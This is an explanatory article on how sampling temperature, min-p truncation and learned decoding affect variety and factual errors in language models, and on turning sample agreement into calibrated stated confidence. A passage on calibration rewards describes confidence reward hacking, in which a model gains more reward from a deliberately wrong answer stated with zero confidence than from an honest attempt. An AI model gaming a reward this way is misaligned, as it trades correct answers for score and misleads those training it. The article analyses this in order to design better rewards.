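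Suppose a model has to fill the gap in "The moon hung ___ above the harbour" and gives logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0 to "low", "pale", "red" and "crooked". Asked when a minor painter was born, it gives the same four logits to 1867, which is right, and to 1868, 1876 and 1859, which are wrong. For a famous painter it gives the right year a logit of 10 and three wrong years 2, 1 and 0. (Each year counts as one token here.)

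| Temperature | Verse: any word but "low" | Minor painter: wrong year | Famous painter: wrong year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.5% | 13.5% | almost 0% |
| 1 | 35.6% | 35.6% | 0.05% |
| 1.5 | 47.7% | 47.7% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 54.5% | 54.5% | 3.5% |

Raising T from 0.5 to 1.5 makes both an unexpected adjective and a wrong year for the minor painter three and a half times as likely. A wrong year for the famous painter is much less likely because the gap between the logits is so large. How often a higher temperature causes a factual error therefore depends on how firmly the model has learned the fact.

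### Temperature as a creativity control

Developers often say that temperature controls creativity. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2. The program always sampled from the 50 most probable tokens. Thirty-six people each rated five stories on five-point scales. They rated each story's novelty and typicality by comparing it with the model's greedy story, and they rated its cohesion (whether the sentences fitted together) and coherence (whether it was easy to follow).

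Novelty rose by 0.31 points per unit of temperature, or about 0.6 points over the whole range. Coherence fell by 0.24 points per unit, meaning that stories became harder to follow. Typicality and cohesion did not change significantly. The effects on novelty and coherence were only just statistically significant, there were only 31 stories, and the raters often disagreed about them, so the sizes are rough. The two slopes are similar in size, but Peeperkorn and colleagues call the link with novelty weak and the link with coherence moderate. These labels depend on how much of the variation in ratings their statistical model explains, which includes differences between raters.

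They also generated 100 stories at each temperature and measured how much each differed in meaning from the story produced by greedy decoding. The ranges overlapped heavily, and the stories at high temperatures did not differ from the greedy story by much more than those at lower ones. Raising the temperature mainly made unusual stories more likely to appear in a small sample.

Later tests also found that temperature adds little variety. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 990 ideas from people with 990 from GPT-4o. On one measure of variety, the people scored 209, while GPT-4o scored 89 at T = 1 and 97 at T = 1.5, so raising the temperature closed about 7% of the gap. At T = 2, much of the output was too garbled to categorise. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), the diversity of GPT-4o's product ideas, measured as 1 minus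 their average similarity, rose from 0.618 at T = 0 to 0.679 at T = 1. Pooling ideas from several models brought diversity almost to the human level, presumably because different models favour different ideas.

Post-training may explain why temperature adds so little variety. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) varied temperature from 0.2 to 1 in a group of OLMo models. Only the version with supervised fine-tuning, which learns by imitating example answers, changed appreciably. The similarity score among its stories fell from 99.2 to 76.9. Changing top-p between 0.85 and 1 had no consistent effect on any model. If reward training has already put nearly all the probability on one continuation, a moderate temperature can redistribute only a little of it.

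Temperature controls variety on some tasks. When Llama 3 8B generated molecules in *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026), variety rose steadily between T = 0.25 and T = 1.5. The share of valid molecules fell noticeably only at 1.25 and 1.5, so raising the temperature below that range increased variety with almost no loss of validity.

For creative writing, that range may end well before T = 1.5. Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026), in *Before and After Temperature*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer 500 creative prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. Two language models, instructed to penalise incoherence, ranked the three answers to each prompt by creativity. Both preferred T = 0.8 somewhat more often than T = 0.3, and they put T = 1.5 last in all but one of their 1,000 rankings. Three of the researchers, who ranked the answers to 150 prompts without seeing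 the temperatures, also put T = 1.5 last almost every time but showed little preference between the other two.

Parupudi and colleagues explain the collapse by measuring how much probability stays on the tokens that make up the top 90% at T = 1. They report 98% at T = 0.8 and 87% at T = 1.5. But these figures cover only the most probable tokens at each position, 200 of them at T = 1.5. At that temperature, 88% of the tokens drawn came from outside the 200, so the true loss must have been far greater. Peeperkorn and colleagues removed all but 50 candidates at every step, which helps explain why their Llama 2 stories stayed readable even at T = 2.

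### Temperature and factual errors

Higher temperatures make some models less accurate. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) asked each factual question ten times and found that accuracy fell with temperature in every model and question set. Small Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases, while GPT-4o-mini and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model were less affected.

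Other tests found almost no difference in error rates between T = 0 and T = 1. *HalluHard* (2026) uses three-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming to measure how often models invent sources, misreport them or write code that calls nonexistent functions. Claude Opus 4.5 had an error rate of 60.0% at T = 0 and 59.6% at T = 1. GLM-4.7 had an error rate of 77.1% at T = 0, 77.2% at T = 0.6 and 77.5% at T = 1. Giving Claude web search cut its rate to 30.2%, so missing information mattered far more than randomness.

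A short calculation shows when to expect a difference. Suppose each question has one right answer and the model's probabilities are accurate. Greedy decoding is then right with the probability of the top answer, max p_i. A sample at T = 1 is right with probability

sum_i p_i²

because the model gives answer i with probability p_i, and that answer is right with probability p_i. For the minor painter, greedy decoding would be right 64% of the time and sampling 48%. If the model instead gave one year 50% and spread the rest thinly over many others, the figures would be 50% and about 25%. But if it were certain, both would be 100%, and if it found all 365 possible birthdays equally likely, both would be 1 in 365.

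Temperature affects a model's error rate most for half-learned facts. It has little effect when the model is nearly certain, even if it is wrong, or when it hasn't learned the fact at all. Answers can still vary when the error rate is stable, because a model can produce a different false citation each time.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, which ran 35 open models at T = 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. A program generated the documents from a database of invented facts, so the right answers were known exactly. At the shortest document length, overall accuracy typically varied by about 2 percentage points between the best and worst temperature, but by more than 70 points between the best and worst model.

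T = 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. On questions about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, a higher temperature gave the fewest invented answers in 53% of combinations. Roig, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, concludes that setting T to 0 can increase fabrication for most models. But three of the four settings were above 0, so one of them would come out best about 75% of the time if temperature made no difference. T = 0 was best in the other 47%, well above the 25% expected by chance, which is slight evidence for T = 0 even on these questions.

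A stronger argument against T = 0 is that greedy decoding can get stuck repeating itself. With documents of about 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B ran on until it hit the length limit in 14% of its answers at T = 0 and 2% at T = 1. Once a repeated phrase becomes the most probable continuation, greedy decoding keeps repeating it, whereas sampling sometimes breaks the loop. According to a passage quoted in *HalluHard*, Google also recommends leaving Gemini 3 at T = 1 and warns that lower settings may cause looping or worse reasoning.

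Less factual text isn't always less useful. In *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B wrote descriptions of molecules to help predict their properties. The descriptions became less factual as temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9, but prediction accuracy stayed within 3%.

### One peak for each question

Averages over many questions can hide opposite effects on individual ones. Orly and colleagues therefore plotted the success rate against temperature separately for each question. They tested two Qwen3 models, Mistral 7B and GPT-OSS 20B, sampling each at 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly every curve had a single peak. Some curves started at 1 at T = 0 and only fell, while others started at 0, rose to a peak and then fell.

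The fitted curves have one peak partly because the smoothing procedure doesn't allow a second. Orly and colleagues adopted this rule because they saw no clear second peaks in the data. They also left out questions that were never solved at any temperature, and those that were solved less than once in a thousand attempts even at the best temperature.

A hypothetical problem shows how accuracy can peak at a temperature above 0. At the first step, the model assigns a 30% probability to the right method and 70% to a wrong one. The solution then needs twenty more tokens, and for each the model assigns a 99.9% probability to the right token and 0.1% to a single wrong one.

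| Temperature | Right first step | Next twenty tokens all right | Problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 100% | 16% |
| 1 | 30% | 98% | 29% |
| 1.5 | 36% | 82% | 30% |
| 2 | 40% | 54% | 21% |
| 3 | 43% | 15% | 6% |

The model's default is wrong at the first step and right at the other twenty, so randomness helps at the first and hurts at the rest. The best single temperature, about 1.25, is a compromise.

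If accuracy peaks at a temperature above 0, the model can reach the right answer even though its default choice is wrong. The default can be wrong even when most of the probability is on answers with the right meaning. If "No" has a probability of 40% and "Yes" and "Correct" have 30% each, greedy decoding outputs "No", but 60% of samples at T = 1 mean yes.

However, a model that can reach an answer doesn't necessarily know it. Someone with an answer key had to pick out the successes, and the curve doesn't show that the model could have done so. Some successes may also be luck, since a blind guess is right one time in fifteen on one of the three question sets. A program that passes its tests is much harder to produce by accident, so a peak at a temperature above 0 on a programming problem is better evidence of ability.

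The position of the peak is a poor guide to how hard a question is for the model. On programming problems, the best temperature for all four models rose slightly as the problems got harder, if peaks very close to 0 are excluded. On mathematics, it rose for three of them but fell for Qwen3-8B, from 1.14 to 0.99. Locating a peak also takes thousands of graded answers, so the peak can't serve as a warning on a new question.

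### Truncation that adapts to the distribution

In the invented problem, sampling the first step at T = 2 and decoding the rest greedily would succeed 40% of the time, more often than using any single temperature throughout. Several methods are designed to add randomness only where it helps.

One of them, min-p truncation, keeps a token only if its probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. This leaves fewer candidates when one token is much more probable than the rest, and more when several are close. With a fraction of one tenth, applied after temperature, the right year is the only candidate left for the famous painter at any temperature below about 3.5. In the verse, all four words stay at T = 2, because even "crooked" is more than a fifth as probable as "low". A writer could then use a high temperature without getting the famous painter's year wrong.

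But min-p also keeps all four years for the minor painter, so the answer is still wrong 54.5% of the time at T = 2. Min-p protects facts that the model has learned firmly, but it can't distinguish a half-learned fact from a free choice of adjective, because the probabilities are identical.

### Temperatures set by entropy or by training

Rules that calculate the temperature from token entropy have the same limitation. The verse and the minor painter's year both have an entropy of 0.95 nats at T = 1, so these rules give them the same temperature. Raising T when entropy is high makes the verse livelier but produces more wrong years, and lowering it does the reverse. *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization* (Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method of this type whose parameters have to be tuned for each task. The tuning accounts for whether the task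 calls for variety, which entropy does not indicate.

A model's internal activations do contain that information, since they reflect the whole prompt. Dhuliawala and colleagues added a small network to Llama 3 8B that reads the activations in the last layer and picks from a list of temperatures, either once per answer or at every token. To train it, they sampled several answers at temperatures the network proposed, scored them with a reward model or by checking correctness, and kept the best and the worst. The loss is

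loss = −ln σ(β ln P(τ_c) − β ln P(τ_r))

Here τ_c and τ_r are the temperatures that produced the best and worst answers, P is the probability the network gave each temperature, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Minimising the loss makes the network more likely to choose the better temperature next time. The network learned low temperatures for mathematics, higher ones for creative writing and intermediate ones for general requests, and it did better than any fixed temperature across these tasks. The temperature it chooses mostly indicates the kind of request, so a low temperature on a mathematics problem doesn't mean that the model can solve it.

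*The End of Manual Decoding* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced AutoDeco, which predicts both a temperature and a top-p value at every token. Its training text was the models' own solutions to mathematics problems, filtered by rejection sampling. Compared with T = 1 and no truncation, AutoDeco raised the average score on four sets of competition problems from 42.6% to 46.1% for a Llama model, but only from 56.1% to 56.5% for Qwen3-30B. On each set of problems tested, it scored within one point of the best fixed settings, which the researchers found by searching on the test questions.

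AutoDeco's temperature seems more likely to carry information about knowledge, because its training loss is the surprisal of the correct token, as in temperature scaling. For a single token, the best T is 0 if the correct token is the model's top choice. If the correct token's logit is below the plain average over the vocabulary, the loss keeps falling as T rises, so no finite T is best. The network must set T without access to the correct token, so it learns a compromise across similar contexts.

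If the model's probabilities are accurate in those contexts, the best compromise is T = 1, whether the top token has a probability of 99% or 20%. A temperature trained this way measures miscalibration, as does one fitted to labelled answers. A model that did not know someone's birthday, and spread its probability accordingly across the possible dates, would get the same temperature as one that knew the date and was rightly confident.

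Wang and colleagues also changed the training in ways that make even this meaning less clear. They ignored a large share (for instance, 60%) of the positions where the model's top token was already correct, which raises the predictions. They then gave more weight to correct tokens that the model already considered plausible, which lowers the predictions.

A request in the prompt can also change the predicted temperature without changing what the model knows about the question. After some extra training, adding a request for low diversity lowered AutoDeco's average temperature from 0.72 to 0.61, and a request for high diversity raised it to 0.82.

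These experiments judged the chosen temperatures by the quality of the resulting answers. A direct test of whether temperatures carry information about knowledge would check whether a predicted temperature helps identify wrong answers when the token probabilities are already known. The closest result is discouraging, because Lamb and colleagues found that semantic entropy was much worse at detecting errors on SQuAD when a small network set the temperature at each position than with a single fitted temperature.

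## Turning variation between samples into stated confidence

Suppose eight of ten sampled answers name Canberra. A user who sees only that answer needs to be told how far to trust it. For the stated confidence to be honest, it should be calibrated and vary with the question. It should also reflect how much the model's answers vary, so that a model with three competing answers doesn't sound sure of one. Whoever provides it should disclose what it can't detect, mainly wrong answers that recur in every sample and variation that occurs because several answers are right.

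In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) call for "faithful" uncertainty, meaning that a model's wording should match its internal state. Under this standard, "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. The answer can still be wrong, and they call such errors "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can fix. But most people would take "I am confident" to mean that the answer is probably right, so faithful wording can mislead anyone who doesn't know the definition.

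### Fitting agreement to accuracy

To turn agreement into a probability, a program samples ten answers to each of a set of questions with known answers, groups them by meaning, and checks how often the most common answer is right at each level of agreement. The results for 1,000 questions might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Samples that agree | Questions | Most common answer right | Confidence to report |
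|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| 9 | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| 8 | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 7 | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| 6 | 70 | 35 | 50% |
| 5 or fewer | 200 | 60 | 30% |

When eight of ten samples agree on a new question, the system reports 70%, because that is how often such answers were right on the labelled set. The 70% is itself an estimate. With only 100 questions in that row, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 78%. Fitting a smooth curve reduces this noise by letting neighbouring rows inform each other. A common choice is

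p = 1/(1 + exp(−a − b s))

where s is the share of samples that agree, and a and b are the numbers that minimise the log loss on the labelled questions.

The reported 70% is calibrated, but it no longer describes how the model's answers split, which was 80% to 20%. A system could report both that eight of ten samples agreed and that answers with that much agreement were right 70% of the time in testing.

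The top row shows how fitting accounts for errors that recur in every sample. Forty of the 400 unanimous answers were wrong, so the system reports 90% confidence in unanimous answers instead of 100%. It can't identify which ones are wrong, but its stated confidence reflects how common such errors are. Fitting doesn't change the ranking of answers, so the AUROC in this example is 0.79 before and after.

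The figures hold only for the conditions of the test. A curve fitted at T = 1 would overstate confidence at T = 0.5, where samples agree more often. A new version of the model or a different kind of question can also make the curve inaccurate.

### Refusing to answer

A system can use the same figures to decide when to abstain. In the example, answering every question gives an error rate of 31%. If the system answers only when at least nine of the ten samples agree, the error rate falls to 13%, but the system withholds 31% of the right answers it could have given. Requiring all ten to agree lowers the error rate only to 10% and withholds 48% of the right answers. No threshold can bring the error rate down to 5%, because too many of the unanimous answers are wrong.

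Yona and colleagues simulated this trade-off for a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong. With an AUROC of 0.71, reducing the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. At 0.85, the top of the range they found in published tests on realistic factual questions, the model still lost about 28% of them. The loss fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. The exact losses depend on the simulated distribution of scores.

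Yona and colleagues prefer hedging to refusing. If a calibrated model is 60% confident in each of a group of answers, refusing to give them discards six right answers for every four errors it prevents. Giving them with a suitable hedge keeps the right ones. Yona and colleagues also propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations. This redefinition doesn't make any answer more accurate, and users still have to check the hedged answers. Hedging therefore suits a person who can check the answer, but not a program that acts on it automatically.

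### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of a single one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right answer. For each labelled question, the program computes a score, such as 1 minus the share of samples that gave the right answer. It sorts the n scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

as the cut-off, where α is the acceptable rate of failure. With 999 labelled questions and α = 0.1, this is the 900th score. For a new question, the program returns every answer whose own score is no higher than the cut-off.

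If the 900th score is 0.8, the program returns every answer that makes up at least 20% of the samples. In the earlier example, where six answers were Canberra, three were Sydney and one was Melbourne, it would return Canberra and Sydney.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means the new question and the labelled ones could equally well have arrived in any order. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it falls within the first 900 at least 90% of the time. The guarantee doesn't require the model to be calibrated or even good. But exchangeability fails if users ask harder questions than the labelled ones, or if the provider updates the model after the test.

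The 90% is also an average over all questions. An answer given by eight of ten samples could be the only one in its set and be right just 70% of the time, as long as other sets contained the right answer more than 90% of the time. And if the right answer never appears in the samples for more than a tenth of the labelled questions, for example because the model repeats the same error in every sample, the cut-off rises to 1. The set must then contain every possible answer, including those that no sample gave, which makes it useless.

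### The cost of sampling

All these methods require several answers to every new question. Farquhar and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes about ten times as much computation as a plain answer, which they note is often similar to the computation needed for the model to write out its reasoning. A model that already reasons at length would have to repeat that reasoning for every sample, so the extra computation would be much larger in absolute terms.

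The adaptive method from Ciosek and colleagues would cut the number of samples from ten to about six on average by stopping early on easy questions. It would also stop early on confident errors, because it can't distinguish them from easy questions, but further samples would probably have repeated those errors anyway.

### Predicting the spread from one answer

Once trained, a probe can estimate a new question's semantic entropy without sampling. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activations whether a question's semantic entropy was high or low. For each training question, they recorded the activations during one greedy answer, then sampled ten more answers at T = 1 and computed their discrete semantic entropy. Training the probe requires questions but no answer key.

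The probes distinguished high from low entropy with AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95 on short answers. They did nearly as well using only the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. A system could therefore decline a question or send it elsewhere without generating an answer.

Some of the probe's success may come from recognising the type of question. For one Llama 2 model, its AUROCs on biomedical questions were very high even in early layers. Kossen and colleagues attribute this to yes-or-no questions, whose answers can have few different meanings and so usually have low entropy. To check that the probe responded to more than question type, they gave the same model TriviaQA questions with a passage containing the answer. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy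 also fell, although it had been trained without passages.

Kossen and colleagues also compared how well the entropy probes and probes trained directly on right and wrong answers detected wrong answers. The two kinds did about equally well on the datasets used for training. On new datasets, the entropy probes' AUROCs were 2 to 11 points higher on a 100-point scale, depending on the model and answer length. Sampling ten answers still worked better than either kind of probe.

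Like semantic entropy, an entropy probe misses errors that recur in every sample. Probes trained on correctness can detect some of these errors, but their training requires labelled answers. To use an entropy probe, the developer needs access to the model's activations, and must fit the probe's score to accuracy before treating it as a probability.

### Asking a model to describe its own answers

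Users read a model's answers but rarely see its entropy scores, and the answers usually sound certain. *MetaFaith* (2025) rated how decisive answers sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found averages near 1 even when the models were very uncertain.

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, asked whether a model can describe its whole range of answers in one reply, such as "I'm 75% sure that it's Paris", followed by the alternatives. To score a reply, they hide a word in a freshly sampled answer and have another language model predict it twice, once after reading the reply and once after reading 50 sampled answers. The score, called SelfReflect, is the average difference between the two predictions, so a lower score indicates that the reply conveys information closer to that in the samples. Complete summaries scored better than slightly incomplete ones 94%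 of the time.

The table gives average scores, multiplied by 1,000, on three sets of factual questions.

| Model | Plain greedy answer | Asked to summarise possible answers | Same, after reasoning | Summary of ten real samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 |

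Asking these models to describe their own uncertainty worked no better than having them answer without hedging, and usually worked worse. After reasoning, Qwen2.5 72B mentioned alternatives on 36% of the questions even though its samples all gave the same answer. Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning did no better. The descriptions improved for nearly every model when a program sampled ten of its answers and had it summarise them. On one set of questions, a model's summaries of its samples scored about as well as summaries by people.

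The sampled summaries also included the right answer more often than greedy answers did (76% versus 71%). They took 3.65 seconds on average, compared with 1.56 for a greedy answer. Sampling in parallel evidently shortens the wait a lot but saves little computation.

### Training hedges to match samples

Models can't reliably describe the spread of their answers when asked, so Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained them to do it in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and measured how often the other nine contradicted each answer. Another model then rewrote the answer with a matching hedge, based on studies of how people interpret hedging words. For example, if eight of the ten samples agree, seven of the other nine (78%) support any one of the eight, and the hedge is "quite likely". They then trained the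 original model on the hedged answers so that a single reply would include the hedge.

They scored each claim's faithfulness as

F = 1 − |D − C|

where D is how decisive the claim sounds and C is the share of samples that don't contradict it. An unhedged claim that 40% of samples contradict scores 0.6. To keep easy questions from dominating the result, they averaged F within ten bands of C and then across the bands. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5 on this measure.

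| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked to express uncertainty | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The improvement carried over to two other sets of factual questions, where OLMo 2 13B scored 0.76 and 0.77. Its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Preparing the data took 15 hours and training each model took about 2.5 hours on one GPU. Once trained, the models can hedge without generating extra samples.

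The training doesn't use correct answers, so these hedges measure how much the model's answers vary, not how accurate they are. If all ten samples repeat a misconception, the training teaches the model to label it "certain". Yona and colleagues also note that a model might learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a name is rare, without tracking its own uncertainty, and that hedges computed before training can become outdated once the model's knowledge changes.

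It is also unclear whether reasoning models are better at expressing their confidence. Yona and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which reasoning models did this better than other models. But *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which tested seven models on five datasets, found that reasoning training alone didn't make the models' wording more faithful to their internal confidence. It also found that three ways of estimating that confidence gave different results on the same text, so a faithfulness score depends partly on which estimate it uses.

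### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning can tie stated confidence to correctness instead of agreement. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), the model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

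p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The derivative of the expected score with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the expected score is highest when the stated confidence q equals p. Its value is then p², which rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier score alone, an honest attempt with a 70% chance of success earns −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. Adding the correctness reward to a logarithmic score doesn't fully solve the problem, since an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success then earns −0.19 on average, still less than a deliberate error. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence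 calibration*, and found that it can occur on practical datasets. They prove that the Brier reward avoids it only if the Brier term has no more weight than correctness.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions after removing none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs from each. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
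|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence carried no information about which answers were right. The calibration reward corrected this with almost no loss of accuracy, but on the other question sets stated confidence still differed from accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. The average probability of the answer tokens from the model trained only on correctness had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly above the 0.69 for trained confidence, but it did worse on the other sets.

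Damani and colleagues also compared the confidences a model stated across repeated answers to the same question. If only one answer can be right, the confidences for different answers shouldn't add up to more than 1. After calibration training, they added up to about 1 on HotpotQA but often to more than 1 on other questions. The model could still state high confidence in two contradictory answers.

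Stating confidence takes far fewer tokens than drawing ten samples. Replies with a written analysis averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 after ordinary training. Leaving out the analysis reduced the average to 113 tokens and raised the calibration error on HotpotQA only to 0.09.

### Later versions of the calibration reward

Work in 2026 found a tension between accuracy and calibration. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the best possible policy and not the course of training. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured a trade-off between the two as the weight of the Brier term changed. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* traces the problem to conflicting gradients, which can push the model's weights in different directions for the two goals. It rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately. *RL-ARC* (2026) instead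 adds confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

Models also tend to use only a few confidence values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that they keep doing so throughout calibration training. In mathematics tests from *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, the confidence values of a Qwen3-8B model trained with the reward from Damani and colleagues gave only 15 usable thresholds for deciding when to abstain.

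Part of the problem is that the model samples its confidence as text, so the number is subject to the same randomness as any other token. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* replaced each sampled number with an average of the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. In mathematics, this raised AUROC from 0.831 to 0.852 for the model trained with the calibration reward, and from 0.775 to 0.864 for one trained only on correctness. The second model's probabilities evidently contained much information that was missing from its sampled numbers.

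The study's own method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, and takes

c = exp(z_H)/(exp(z_H) + exp(z_L))

as the confidence, where z_H and z_L are their logits. Because this number involves no sampling, training can adjust it directly. It gave 372 usable thresholds in mathematics. When each system answered only the half of the questions on which it was most confident, CREDO was right 98.6% of the time in mathematics and 88.5% in programming, compared with 95.2% and 80.9% for the reward from Damani and colleagues. Unlike a stated percentage, however, this figure is available only to someone who can read the model's logits.

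### Rewarding agreement

Training a model to agree with itself is riskier than training it to predict its accuracy. Suppose a developer has no answer key and rewards each sample for matching the most common answer. If the model is right 55% of the time on one two-choice question and 45% of the time on another, training will move it towards giving the majority answer every time. Its accuracy will rise towards 100% on the first question and fall towards 0% on the second, while semantic entropy falls towards zero on both.

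Such training can still improve average accuracy, because the most common answer is often right. Yona and colleagues cite experiments in which rewards based on a model's own internal signals improved its reasoning. In the simplified case here, though, the model can become no more accurate than a majority vote over its original samples.

If training made the model always give its most common answer to each of the 1,000 questions in the table, all ten samples would agree every time. The old curve would then assign 90% confidence to every answer, although only 69% are right. Refitting the curve would correct the figure to 69%, but every answer would still get the same figure, so it would not separate right answers from wrong ones, and the AUROC would be 0.5.

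A model trained to hedge could learn to match its words to its samples by varying its answers less instead of hedging more. To guard against this, Eikema and colleagues drew the training answers from the model's own unaltered distribution. They then checked how far training had shifted the spread of meanings across samples, and report only a minimal shift. A developer who uses agreement between samples as a warning signal can run the same check after any further training and retest the signal against labelled answers.
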